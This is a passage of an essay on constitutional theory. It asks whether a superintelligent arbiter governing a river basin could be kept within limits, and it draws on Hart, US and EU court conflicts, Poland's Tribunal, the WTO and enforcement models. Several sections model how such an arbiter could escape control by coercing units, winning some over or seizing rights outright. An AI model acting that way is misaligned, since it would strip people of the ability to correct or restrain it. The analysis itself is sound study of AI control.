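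Two models can also interpret the same words differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes an experiment in which different models used identical written principles to choose between pairs of responses. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A single model agreed with itself across repeated runs 80.5 percent of the time, so part of the disagreement between models was noise and part came from different readings of the text.

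If this carried over to far more capable systems, the units would be choosing a reading of the constitution when they chose their arbiter. One candidate might understand "able to handle it" as the city does and another as the basin authority does, and both might apply their readings consistently and defend them well. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) warns against treating persuasive output as proof of a principled process, since models can produce convincing legal rhetoric without doing the legal reasoning. The units would judge the arbiter largely by its published reasons, so they might not recognize a wrong call if it was argued well.

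### Precise rules and binding precedent

The units could try to leave the arbiter less to interpret by replacing "able to handle it" with a more precise rule, for example that a city may divert up to 5 percent of the river for 14 days when its reservoirs are less than a fifth full. Kelsen would have approved of this precision. Such a rule would prevent many disputes, and the units' own engineers could check whether the arbiter had applied it correctly.

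In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart explains why a constitution cannot consist entirely of such precise rules. People cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in situations they never imagined. A very precise rule settles those situations anyway, "in the dark". The 5 percent rule would permit a diversion that destroyed the protected site on its third day, even if nobody had considered the site when writing the rule.

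Hart blamed the difficulty on our being "men, not gods", and a superintelligence would reduce it. It could describe thousands of possible droughts and ask the units to decide in advance what should happen in each. The units would then make many of the choices that would otherwise fall to the arbiter, which seems a better use of its abilities than letting it choose for them. But foresight would not make the city and the religious community agree on what a sacred site is worth. They would leave the hardest cases open or cover them with vague wording, and the arbiter would still have to decide them.

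Experiments with AI give modest support to clearer drafting. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models applied 56 rules from a constitution written for AI systems. Most leaned towards broad readings, and on many rules at least one model often disagreed with the others. Clearer rules and added instructions on how to interpret them showed some promise in reducing the disagreement. But instructions for interpretation are themselves general rules that need interpreting, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out, citing Hart. The paper suggests combining written principles with worked examples, much as courts combine statutes with precedents.

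A constitution could also bind the arbiter to its own earlier rulings. Hart describes two ways a court can follow a precedent and still change the law. It can narrow the earlier rule by finding a relevant difference between the cases, or widen the rule by dropping a restriction it now considers unnecessary. Because there is no complete list of relevant differences, an arbiter that had once allowed a city to divert a river could refuse the next city because the season, the fish or the terms of an old contract were different. A superintelligence would find more such differences than any human judge, and better arguments for why they mattered.

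Precedent still constrains human courts a good deal. Hart points out that the English system has produced a vast number of rules as definite as any statute. The constraint is stronger because many judges apply the same precedents and an appeal court can reject a distinction it finds spurious. In the basin, the arbiter would be the only judge applying its precedents, and a city that objected to a distinction would have to persuade the same arbiter that drew it.

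## Federations and unions where the last word is disputed

Hobbes expected an order without an agreed final judge to break apart or end in war. Several federations and unions have tested this prediction, because their members have argued for decades over who decides the limits of central power. The United States fought a civil war during its dispute, while the European Union has had a similar one since 1964 without violence. The members of the World Trade Organization agreed on a final judge, but one of them later stopped it from functioning.

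### Madison's tribunal and its critics

The American dispute is older than the federal government. In *Federalist No. 39*, published in January 1788, Madison assured New Yorkers that the states would keep a "residuary and inviolable sovereignty" over everything the new constitution did not assign to the central government. He conceded that a tribunal belonging to the central government would have to decide where the boundary lay. Without one, he expected "an appeal to the sword" and the end of the union. He thought the usual precautions would keep the tribunal's judges impartial.

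Supporters of a superintelligent arbiter could make almost the same argument. But Madison's tribunal was a court, and Hamilton wrote four months later that it would control neither the army nor public money.

Ten years later, Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the federal government, and federal judges enforced the law against the opposition's newspapers. Kentucky's legislature responded with the Kentucky Resolutions of 1798, which Thomas Jefferson, then vice president, had secretly drafted. The resolutions treated the constitution as a compact between states and denied that the federal government was the "exclusive or final judge" of its own powers, since its discretion would then replace the constitution as the limit on those powers. They held that when the parties to a compact have no common judge, each party may decide for itself whether the compact has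 been breached and what the remedy should be.

Virginia passed a milder version, which Madison drafted. No other state agreed, and several replied that such questions belonged to the federal courts. Jefferson's election as president ended the quarrel. He took office in 1801, the law expired, and he pardoned the people convicted under it. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

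The argument returned in January 1830, when Senators Robert Hayne of South Carolina and Daniel Webster of Massachusetts turned a debate on public land into one about the nature of the union. South Carolina objected to a tariff that protected northern manufacturers. Hayne argued that a federal court could not judge impartially between a state and the federal government, because it was part of that government. Webster answered that a government answerable to each state separately would be the servant of "four-and-twenty masters". He thought the constitution had settled who decides, by making federal law supreme and giving federal courts the cases that arise under it. If states could judge for themselves, he said, customs officers would face the state militia.

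Hayne was right that Webster's judge, the Supreme Court, was part of the federal government and so belonged to one of the parties. But his own proposal left no judge at all, as Webster correctly objected. In 1832 South Carolina declared the tariff void and barred appeals to the Supreme Court. Congress authorized President Andrew Jackson to use force, but it also lowered the tariff. South Carolina then withdrew its declaration but declared the law authorizing force void, and neither side conceded the principle.

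The Supreme Court could do little by itself in these years. In 1832 it held that Georgia had unlawfully convicted a missionary, Samuel Worcester, for living in Cherokee territory without a state licence. Georgia kept him in prison until the governor pardoned him the following year.

### Lincoln, the war and Little Rock

In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court tried to settle the national conflict over slavery. It held that Black Americans descended from slaves could not be citizens, and that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. Abraham Lincoln accepted that the judgment bound the parties to the case but denied that it fixed national policy. In his inaugural address of March 1861, he said that if the Court's decisions in private lawsuits irrevocably settled vital public questions, the people would have "ceased to be their own rulers".

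Lincoln's distinction would be useful to units under an arbiter. A city could obey the ruling on this year's diversion and still contest the arbiter's reading of "able to handle it" in the next drought, and other cities would not have to treat that reading as law. This would interrupt the process in Stone Sweet's model by which rulings become rules, but the same dispute would keep coming back.

Congress banned slavery in the territories in 1862 despite *Dred Scott*, and constitutional amendments after the Civil War overturned the rest of the decision. The war gives Hobbes some support, because no agreed body could decide whether a state might leave the union, and the two sides settled the question by fighting. The Supreme Court held secession void in 1869, four years after the Confederacy surrendered.

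The war is much weaker evidence that an accepted final judge would have kept the peace. The states that seceded had won in the Supreme Court and lost a presidential election. Some of the Court's loudest critics were northerners. In 1859 Wisconsin's legislature reused the wording of the Kentucky Resolutions against a ruling that upheld the federal fugitive slave law. A judge's authority could not make either side accept defeat on slavery, and *Dred Scott* probably made compromise harder by declaring one possible compromise unconstitutional.

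The Civil War did not give the Supreme Court the last word either. Congress changed the number of justices three times in the 1860s. In 1868 it removed the Court's jurisdiction over a pending appeal that threatened military government in the South, and the justices accepted this and dismissed the case.

The Court made its strongest claim ninety years later. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas, Orval Faubus, used the National Guard to keep nine Black pupils out of Central High School in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to get them in. The school board then asked to postpone integration because of the disorder. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Court refused, in an opinion that all nine justices signed. They declared the federal judiciary "supreme in the exposition of the law of the Constitution" and attributed this principle to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which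 the Court had held, more narrowly, that judges may not apply an unconstitutional law.

Faubus closed Little Rock's public high schools for a year. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg reports in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that barely one in a hundred Black children in the southern states attended school with white children ten years after the Court ruled segregation unlawful. By 1972 about nine in ten did. Most of the change came after 1964, when Congress allowed the government to sue segregated districts and withhold federal money from them.

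Judicial supremacy has therefore prevailed most clearly over the states, with the help of the president's troops and Congress's money. It is less complete over the president and Congress, who choose the justices and control much of the Court's jurisdiction. Constitutional amendments have also reversed several of the Court's decisions. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1957 that the Court seldom resists a lasting national majority for long, because presidents keep appointing new justices. New appointments can also lead the Court to reverse itself, as in 2022, when it overturned its 1973 decision on abortion after President Trump had appointed three justices.

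### The Court of Justice and the national courts

The European dispute began when Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, refused to pay an electricity bill after Italy nationalized the industry, in which he owned shares. Italy's constitutional court held that a later Italian statute prevailed over the treaty that had founded the European Economic Community. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Community's Court of Justice disagreed. According to the English text published by CVCE, an archive on European integration, the judges reasoned that the states had limited their sovereign rights and created a body of law that bound them. That law could not be "overridden by domestic legal provisions, however framed", or it would stop being law common to them all.

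The treaty contained no clause giving European law primacy, but the states later affirmed the principle in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty. EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* lists the declaration beside the *Costa* judgment. In an opinion available on the legal database Lexploria, the Court's adviser in *Costa* warned that a conflict with the highest national courts could seriously damage a system that depended on their cooperation.

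Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that European law usually comes first, but for a different reason. In its view, European law applies in Germany because the German constitution allows it to, so the constitution also sets the limits. In 1974 the court said it would check Community law against German basic rights "so long as" (*solange*) the Community had no adequate catalogue of rights of its own. The Court of Justice was already developing its own protection of rights, and it expanded that protection in the following years. In 1986 the German court promised not to use its power of review so long as European protection remained essentially equivalent to Germany's.

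In its 1993 decision on the Maastricht Treaty, the German court added a second check, ruling that acts of European institutions would not bind anyone in Germany if they exceeded the powers the states had given those institutions. Both the German court and the Court of Justice now claimed competence-competence, the authority to decide where the Union's powers ended. For 27 years the German court never declared a European act beyond those powers. But in 2012 the Czech constitutional court declared that a Court of Justice ruling had exceeded them, and in 2016 the Danish Supreme Court refused to follow another.

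### The bond-buying judgment

On May 5, 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a 2018 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice had approved the Public Sector Purchase Programme. Under the programme, the European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion in bonds. The German court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) sets out its reasons. The judges held that the Court of Justice had ignored the programme's effects on savers, tenants, banks and governments when it asked whether the purchases were proportionate. They called its review "not comprehensible" and concluded that the Court of Justice had exceeded its own powers by approving the programme on that basis. They ruled that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB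 showed that it had weighed these effects.

The German judges acknowledged that if every state's courts could readily overrule European acts, European law would no longer apply uniformly. They also saw that if no national court ever could, European institutions would have exclusive authority over the treaties, even when they called an amendment an interpretation. The Federal Constitutional Court tried to avoid both outcomes by deferring to any reading that followed recognized methods and was not arbitrary, even if there were weighty arguments against it. In the same judgment, it accepted the Court of Justice's finding that the programme did not unlawfully finance governments, despite considerable doubts. Its position resembles that of Hart's cricket players, who can accept some wrong calls as long as the scorer is still trying to apply the rules.

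According to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*, the Court of Justice restated three days later that it alone could find a European institution in breach of European law. In practice, the institutions worked around the disagreement. The ECB discussed the programme's proportionality at its meeting in early June. On June 26 the Bundesbank gave the German finance ministry the documents, some of them classified, and six days later the German parliament declared by a broad majority that they met the German court's requirements. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021) describes how two groups of litigants asked for stricter enforcement. The judges refused, partly because the government and parliament had wide discretion over how to comply.

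The European Commission took legal action against Germany in June 2021 and dropped it in December. Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well?*, quotes the Commission's reasons, which were that the German government had recognized the Court of Justice's decisions as final and binding and had promised to use all its means to prevent another judgment like the one that prompted the action. Giegerich regards this as a complete disavowal of the German court. He also points out that a government has few ways to control an independent court, and that a court has authority only as far as it can persuade the other branches. The German court did not withdraw its claim, and the Bundesbank never had to leave the programme.

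### Poland's tribunal

Poland's conflict with the Court of Justice went much further. On October 7, 2021, in a case brought by the prime minister (K 3/21), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that several articles of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, violated the Polish constitution. The ruling stopped Polish judges from using EU law to question how other judges were appointed, at a time when the government was trying to control the courts. Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* adds that the Tribunal did not first put its doubts to the Court of Justice, as the German judges had done before their ruling on the bonds.

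The Court of Justice answered on December 18, 2025 that only the EU courts may decide how far the Union's powers extend, and that a national court with doubts may raise them only by asking the Court of Justice (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). Wahl (2026) explains in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* that a national court cannot avoid the primacy of EU law by appealing to its constitutional identity or by reviewing whether the Union has exceeded its powers. This reasoning implies that the German judges were also wrong in 2020.

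The Court also held that the Polish Tribunal was not an independent court, because of irregularities in the appointment of three judges in 2015 and its president in 2016. A new Polish government had already withdrawn the country's defence. A former prime minister from the previous ruling party, Law and Justice, called the judgment a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). Jaraczewski and Pech (2026) raised a contrasting objection in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, asking whether treating the Tribunal's output as judgments at all had been a category error.

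The ruling did not settle who sits on the Tribunal. *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (Szczerbiak, 2026) reports that the new parliament elected eight judges in 2026 and that President Karol Nawrocki refused to swear in five. The five took their oaths without him. At the end of October one of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, claimed seniority, suspended the Tribunal's president and his deputy for a month, and took charge under state escort.

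She then called a general assembly, which only eight of the 15 judges attended. Critics said the law required two-thirds, or ten. Her supporters excluded the two suspended judges and one whose original appointment they disputed, leaving 12, so that eight was enough. But this count was correct only if she had the authority to suspend her colleagues, which was the question in dispute.

On November 18 the Supreme Court sided with Nawrocki, holding that only judges who take the oath in the president's presence can issue valid rulings. It added that the Tribunal's rulings take effect even if the government refuses to publish them, as it had refused to publish 85. The justice minister replied that the resolution was invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it (Notes from Poland, *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal*, 2026). On December 4 the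 eight judges met again and adopted a plan to assign pending cases in alphabetical order. The suspended president had called them usurpers whose decisions were all unlawful (Rzeczpospolita, *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach*, 2026).

Poland shows Hobbes's regress in practice, because whenever a body rules on who may judge, others challenge that body's own standing. The dispute has not led to war, but it has done considerable harm. Szczerbiak warns of a "legal dualism" in which people accept a court's authority according to their political allegiance.

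### Constitutional pluralism and its critics

The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick thought that the Court of Justice and the German court could both be right. In work from the 1990s he applied Hart's account of legal systems to Europe. European law has its own rule of recognition, under which the Court of Justice has the final say on how far European law extends. Each national constitution has another, under which a national court has the final say on how far European law applies in that country. Since neither system derives its validity from the other, no legal fact makes one court superior, and some disputes have two final judges. This view became known as constitutional pluralism.

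MacCormick later suggested that international law could hold the two systems together and offer a way to arbitrate between them, which seems to bring back a judge above both systems. Others looked for a common method instead. Miguel Poiares Maduro, a legal scholar and former adviser to the Court of Justice, proposed that each court should justify its decisions in terms that courts elsewhere in the Union could adopt. The legal scholar Mattias Kumm wanted courts to weigh shared principles, so that a national court would resist European law only when its own constitution gave it an especially strong reason.

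In *Peaceful Contestation*, Kukovec argues that a polycentric order needs many decision-making centres that can keep contesting the rules and their own powers through courts and politics. Once this contestation stops, the system becomes ordinary federalism or multilevel government. If Kukovec is right, an arbiter that permanently settled every dispute about powers would end the polycentric order, even if all its rulings were excellent.

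Martin Loughlin, a scholar of public law, argued in a 2014 article that "constitutional pluralism" is an oxymoron. In his view, a modern constitution establishes a single ultimate authority. If two bodies claim that authority over the same people, they are in a political contest that no constitution has resolved, and calling it pluralism hides the disagreement. Pettit would reply that a whole system can be sovereign without any supreme part. But this holds only if the parts together produce coherent law, and two courts giving opposite orders do not.

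The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen made a more practical objection in 2016. He argued that the arrangement is unsustainable because common rules cannot survive if each national court may exempt its own country. He thinks that when a national constitution truly conflicts with European law, the country should amend its constitution, persuade the others to change European law, or leave. In later work with Laurent Pech, he argued that the governments of Hungary and Poland had used the language of pluralism to defend their capture of the courts.

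K 3/21 gives this objection considerable force. Pluralism gives a captured court the same standing as an honest one unless it adds a test of independence, which somebody then has to apply. Diritti Comparati concludes that pluralism cannot accommodate courts that reject the values on which the Union rests. Still, "unsustainable" seems too strong for a disagreement between the German court and the Court of Justice that has lasted 52 years. It has lasted mainly because both sides usually preferred to avoid a decisive confrontation, which Poland's leaders were much readier to force.

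### How one member disabled the Appellate Body

The WTO's Appellate Body was a court of appeal for trade disputes, with seven judges, three of whom had to hear each case. Appointments needed the consent of every WTO member, so any one state could block them. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* reports that the United States has done so since 2017, complaining of judicial overreach after rulings including one on its cotton subsidies. On December 10, 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges ended, and the court lost its quorum.

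In June 2026 the United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body for the 98th time, despite a request from 130 members, according to Kanth (2026, *Trade*). Panels still hear cases, but a state can stop a panel's ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeal. Kanth (2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*) reports that the United States did this in February with a ruling about its own tax credits. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute appeal system among themselves.

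The episode shows that a member can disable an arbiter without overruling a single decision. It also shows how badly a unanimity rule can work, since it lets the unit that most dislikes the arbiter's rulings decide for all the others. The tactic worked only because human judges' terms expire, whereas a superintelligent arbiter would presumably stay in office until somebody removed it. To create a similar check, the units could give it a fixed term, after which its authority would lapse unless, say, two-thirds of them renewed it.

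### Where the limits came from

The five tests for an apex give different results for the three courts:

| | US Supreme Court | EU Court of Justice | WTO Appellate Body before 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling | Constitutional amendment, or a later Court | Treaty change that every state accepts | Only if every member agreed to reject a ruling |
| Jurisdiction | Judges for itself, but Congress can remove many cases | Claims the exclusive right to judge; some national courts deny it | Judged for itself, over American objections |
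| Execution | Needs officials, and in Little Rock needed soldiers | Needs national courts and officials; can fine states | Needed the winning state to retaliate |
| Replacement | President and Senate fill vacancies | Governments jointly appoint judges for six-year terms | Any member could block an appointment |
| Meta-rules | No formal power; great influence through interpretation | No formal power; announced primacy in 1964 | No formal power; its readings of the rules provoked the blockade |

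The WTO's Appellate Body was the easiest of the three to disable, even though its rulings were on paper the hardest to overrule. It was stopped through control over appointments, whereas the American and European courts were limited mainly by their need for others to help carry out their rulings. None of the three came close to being an apex, although two of them claimed very broad authority.

Poland's Tribunal also depended on others for money. After parliament cut its budget, the Tribunal ruled the cuts unconstitutional, but its judges still went unpaid for months, according to Polskie Radio. The European Union also put financial pressure on Poland. XYZ's *Poland's Constitutional Tribunal fails to meet the standards of an impartial court* mentions daily fines for disobeying an order of the Court of Justice, and the American news site TribLive reports that the Commission suspended payments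 to the country.

A superintelligent arbiter with its own control of the gates would not depend on anyone in these ways. These cases are therefore good evidence that an order can last for decades without agreeing on who has the last word, but they offer no example of a judge that could enforce its own rulings. (Political scientists have separate models of why governments obey courts that cannot.)

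It also mattered that the rival courts had similar abilities. When the German judges called the Court of Justice's reasoning "not comprehensible", they meant that trained lawyers could not justify it by accepted methods. If the arbiter reasoned far beyond the basin's lawyers, their failure to follow a ruling would no longer suggest that it was wrong, and their approval would not show much either. The central bank's documents satisfied the German parliament in six days, and a much more capable institution could probably satisfy it sooner.

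Conditional acceptance seems easier to apply to a superintelligent arbiter. For example, the units' courts could promise to follow the arbiter "so long as" it published river measurements that their own engineers could check. The German court's condition may have encouraged the Court of Justice to protect rights better, without the German judges ever having to carry out their threat. But such a condition works only if someone besides the arbiter can tell whether it is met, and the units can still refuse to follow the arbiter when it is not.

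Emergencies also leave little time to settle who has the last word. The German court could give the ECB three months to explain itself, and the dispute over Costa's electricity bill could wait for judges in two countries, but the emergency diversion could not wait. The ECB kept buying bonds while the lawyers argued, and in a drought whoever controls the gates could likewise act before the dispute was settled.

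## Whether an arbiter that needs no help can be limited

A court with no force of its own depends on other people to carry out its rulings. They can refuse, so the court must stay within what enough of them will accept. The American and European courts worked under this limit. An arbiter that controlled the gates itself would not, so the units would need another way to restrain it.

Staton and Moore (2011), in *Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics*, argue that national and international courts differ less in this weakness than they seem to, even though a national court has the police behind it. The police will make one citizen pay another, but when a court rules against the government, they work for the losing side. Staton and Moore call a court powerful only if its judges decide for themselves and the government obeys decisions it dislikes. Obedience alone doesn't show that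 a court is powerful, because a government will also obey a court that always rules as the government wishes.

In the United States, obedience to federal courts is partly a habit. *The Origins and Fragility of Judicial Independence* (2018) treats it as a convention that developed after a long period in which people accepted some defiance, with the civil rights movement as the transition. Such a convention probably lasts only while officials expect trouble for breaking it, and that trouble has to come from someone other than the court.

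### How citizens hold a ruler to limits

The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, traced that trouble to citizens acting together. His model has one ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can violate the rights of one group, both or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. The ruler falls only if both resist, and a group loses something by resisting whether or not it succeeds.

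Suppose, to use simple numbers, that a violation costs its victim 3, resisting costs 1, and successful resistance reverses the violation. If the ruler has violated the rights of both groups, they face these results:

| | B resists | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A −1, B −1 | A −4, B −3 |
| A gives way | A −3, B −4 | A −3, B −3 |

Each group does best by doing what the other does, whether that is resisting or giving way. Either pattern can therefore last, and the ruler's behaviour depends on which one he expects. If he expects both groups to resist, he leaves them alone, and neither has to resist. This is a self-enforcing constitution, which lasts because respecting its limits is in the ruler's own interest.

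A shrewder ruler would violate only A's rights. A cannot win alone, and in a single round B has no reason to spend 1 on A's behalf because it has lost nothing. If the two groups expect to live under this ruler for years, B may help for fear of being next. Spending 1 now is worthwhile if it removes a greater than one-in-three chance of losing 3 later. But the ruler can also share the proceeds with B, and with B's support may keep abusing A and stay in power indefinitely.

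The groups also disagree about what counts as a violation. Weingast's solution is a constitution or pact that marks a few limits clearly, so that each group can recognize a breach and expect the other to act on it. In one of his examples, England in the 1680s, Charles II used new town charters to weaken the Whigs, and the Tories tolerated it. His brother James II then turned on the Tories too, and in 1688 leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things that no king was allowed to do again, which gave the two parties a shared standard for judging later kings.

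The units of the river basin would have trouble uniting against an arbiter that misread "able to handle it", because they disagree about what the phrase means. They could unite more easily behind a rule that the arbiter may never close a city's water intake for more than a day. But Weingast's result assumes that the groups win if they act together, and that might not be true against a superintelligence.

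### One interpreter and many enforcers

Weingast later worked with Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, on how people can enforce law without a state. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, they object that most accounts of the rule of law assume either that an enforcer already exists or that people like to comply. In 2012 they published a model that assumes neither. In the model, agents acting individually sustain a legal order with no central enforcement agency, as Truth on the Market's *What is Law?* explains.

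Two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller. Each pays a price P in advance, and each proper delivery costs the seller c. Now and then the seller has a chance to save c by cheating one of the buyers. The buyers' only weapon is to stop buying for one period, which costs the seller a profit of P − c for each buyer who stays away. Because this loss comes later, the seller discounts it by a factor δ, between 0 and 1. A joint boycott deters cheating if

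2δ(P − c) > c

If P is 60, c is 36 and δ is 0.9, a boycott by one buyer costs the seller about 22, which is less than the 36 saved by cheating. A boycott by both costs about 43, so the buyers can deter cheating only by acting together.

Each buyer has a private idea of what the contract promised, which neither the seller nor the other buyer can predict, so the two buyers can't just agree to boycott whenever one of them feels cheated. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution that announces which deliveries are wrongful. It cannot coerce anyone, and each buyer still decides independently whether to boycott.

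A boycott is costly for a buyer who was not cheated, and even the cheated buyer's loss is already in the past. They take part because of what a refusal would reveal. If one buyer ignores an announcement, everyone concludes that this buyer no longer supports the arrangement, and the seller can cheat freely from then on. A buyer who expects the other to join will boycott if the institution recognizes enough of the wrongs that matter to that buyer. Let V be the value of a good delivery, θ the chance in each period that the seller could cheat this buyer, and r the share of those wrongs that the institution would also call wrongful. The condition is:

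r ≥ [(1 − δ) / δ] × [(1 − θ)V − P] / θV

With V at 100, θ at 0.2 and the other numbers as before, r must be at least 0.11, so the institution keeps this buyer's support if it recognizes at least one wrong in nine. A buyer who is less patient, or who doubts that the other will join, needs a higher share.

This model is the best formal support for the view that an order can have a single judge and stay polycentric. Hadfield and Weingast think there should be only one judge, because buyers who follow different interpreters might boycott at different times. They suggest this is why complex legal systems usually have one supreme court. The judge also has to be predictable, public, and open to arguments from the parties, since otherwise the buyers could not tell whether it served them. In the basin, the arbiter could declare that the city had broken its agreement to leave water in the river, and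 the neighbouring units could then suspend their emergency supplies to the city until it complied.

However, the institution in the model has no aims of its own and makes no strategic decisions, and only the seller can do wrong. A buyer who thinks the institution has become corrupt can only stop joining boycotts, which ends the protection for both buyers. The buyer in the example gains from the arrangement even if the institution overlooks eight out of nine wrongs, so the threat to stop does little to restrain a bad interpreter.

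The model also guarantees protection only to those whose help is needed for enforcement. Hadfield and Weingast imagine adding a peasant as a third buyer alongside two elite buyers who can punish the seller by themselves. The rules then need not cover wrongs against the peasant. Likewise, if the city and the basin authority could together enforce every ruling, the rules would not have to protect a religious community with no water to withhold.

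In a later paper, according to Econlib, Hadfield and Weingast go further and argue that the rule of law is stable only where private people do a substantial amount of the enforcing. If this is right, an arbiter that took over all enforcement would weaken the law even if it ruled fairly, because the units would lose the habit of enforcing it together. But the argument is about human governments, which need a good deal of cooperation to keep order, and a superintelligence might not need it.

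### How a weak court gains authority

Hadfield and Weingast do not model how people come to accept an interpreter. The political scientist Clifford Carrubba addressed this problem in a 2009 model that links governments' compliance to a court's legitimacy in federal and international systems. Carrubba and Gabel (2013), in *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*, describe how compliance and legitimacy can reinforce each other. When a government obeys a ruling against it, the public comes to respect the court more, and the next government has more to lose by defying it.

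The circle has to start somewhere, and a new court has no respect to draw on. Carrubba and Gabel find the starting point in the reasons governments had for making an agreement. Each government would like the others to follow the rules while it breaks them, but all of them prefer general compliance to none. The cost of complying also changes over time, and only the government concerned knows what it is. When n governments gain b each from one government's compliance, m others lose c each, and compliance costs that government k, the group as a whole benefits if

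nb − mc − k > 0

Suppose three units would each gain 3 if the city reduced its pumping, another would lose 2, and the city would lose 5. The total is 9 − 2 − 5 = 2, so the group benefits. If a drought raises the city's loss to 8, the total falls to −1, and the members would have preferred in advance to excuse the city.

In the model, a court can help the members tell these situations apart. A complaint alerts everyone to a possible violation, and other governments file briefs that reveal which side they support. A government obeys rulings because the other members may stop cooperating with it if it doesn't. The court can therefore secure only compliance that serves the members' original goals.

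Compliance records are hard to interpret because plaintiffs and courts often avoid confronting a government that would defy a ruling. Carrubba and Gabel imagine a government that breaks the rules 90 times in 100 and would obey an adverse ruling in only 5 of those cases. Plaintiffs avoid most of the hopeless cases, so only 10 reach court. The court foresees defiance in 4 of them and rules for the government. It rules against the government in the other 6, and the government obeys 5 times. The record shows compliance with five of six adverse rulings, although 85 of the 90 violations go uncorrected.

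In 2003 France announced a bailout of the engineering company Alstom without consulting the European Commission, although EU law required it to. The Commission called the plan illegal but approved a version of it the following May. Nobody went to court, so the dispute doesn't appear in the court's record. Carrubba and Gabel think the Commission may have stayed out of court because it feared that France would ignore a judgment.

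Units might comply with an arbiter that enforced its own rulings about as often as they comply with a cautious court, but they would do so for a different reason.

### Five units and one arbiter

An example with invented numbers shows when coordination stops working. Five units each have a strength of 1. The stronger side wins any conflict, and a tie changes nothing. Each unit may support the arbiter, oppose it or stay out.

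| Arbiter's strength | Help it needs against one defiant unit | Units needed to stop it if the rest stay out | Units needed to stop it if the rest help it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two units | One | Three |
| 2 | None | Three | Four |
| 6 | None | Impossible | Impossible |

An arbiter of strength 0 is like Hamilton's court. If the city defies a ruling, one other unit can only tie with it, so two must act. They need to agree that the ruling deserves support, which is the problem that Hadfield and Weingast's institution solves. If the arbiter oversteps, the city can ignore it unless other units help the arbiter.

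At strength 2 the arbiter can coerce any single unit without help, but it loses to three acting together. The units can now protect themselves by coordinating, as in Weingast's model, but the arbiter can respond as Weingast's ruler does, by winning some of them over. If it wins over two units with favourable rulings, its side has a strength of 4 against the remaining 3.

At strength 6, the arbiter defeats all five units even if they fight together. They would lose even if they shared a clear constitution, agreed that the arbiter had violated it and trusted each other completely. Any remaining limit would have to come from the arbiter's own goals, or from something it needs that the units can withhold.

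The units would probably lose control before the arbiter became stronger than all of them combined, so waiting for proof that it had would probably mean acting too late. At strength 4, the arbiter still loses to all five units together, but it ties if one unit stays out and wins if one changes sides.

Real strength can't be reduced to a single number, because an arbiter might control the gates but depend on the city for electricity, or have no weapons but control every unit's bank account. The illustration is still useful for asking how many units would have to cooperate, and how many would have to be disloyal for the effort to fail.

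### Several sovereigns in one state

The economist Alexander Salter's *Sovereignty as Exchange of Political Property Rights* similarly defines a sovereign as a party to a political bargain that holds without a third party to enforce it. People bargain over particular political rights, such as the right to tax or to judge, and whoever can uphold their own claim to a right is sovereign over it. A state can therefore have several sovereigns. Louis XIV, for example, commanded the French state in worldly affairs but still needed the bishops in spiritual ones.

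Salter explains such divisions with a tax example. A king who can tax without limit promises to keep taxes low, but his subjects produce less because they know he could seize their harvest later. If he gives a council a veto over taxes, his subjects can trust the promise, and he may end up with more revenue. Both sides uphold the arrangement because both gain from it. On this account, an arbiter could be sovereign over interpreting the basin's constitution while the city remained sovereign over its waterworks.

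A bargain of this kind lasts only if breaking it is expensive. Suppose that respecting the units' rights is worth A to the arbiter each year, and that seizing those rights is worth C once, after which the units never cooperate again. If the arbiter discounts each further year by β, it keeps the bargain when

A / (1 − β) > C

If A is 3, C is 10 and β is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and seizure only 10. But the comparison assumes the units can stop cooperating. An arbiter of strength 6 might seize the rights and still collect its 3 a year afterwards. Seizure would then be worth 10 + 27 = 37, so the arbiter would keep the bargain only if it had some other reason to.

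Salter points out that even a dominant power may hold back, because it would suffer losses in a conflict and because a weak neighbour will fight if conditions become bad enough. The units could perhaps threaten to wreck the waterworks. In Salter's terms, though, they would have lost their sovereignty and become vassals of a stronger power that could cancel their rights.

Salter's theory therefore allows for a polycentric order but does not guarantee one. It also counts a criminal gang as sovereign if the gang can enforce its own claims, so it does not show whether an arrangement is legitimate. It is useful here for considering each right separately and asking who could defend it if the bargain failed.

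### Separating interpretation from enforcement

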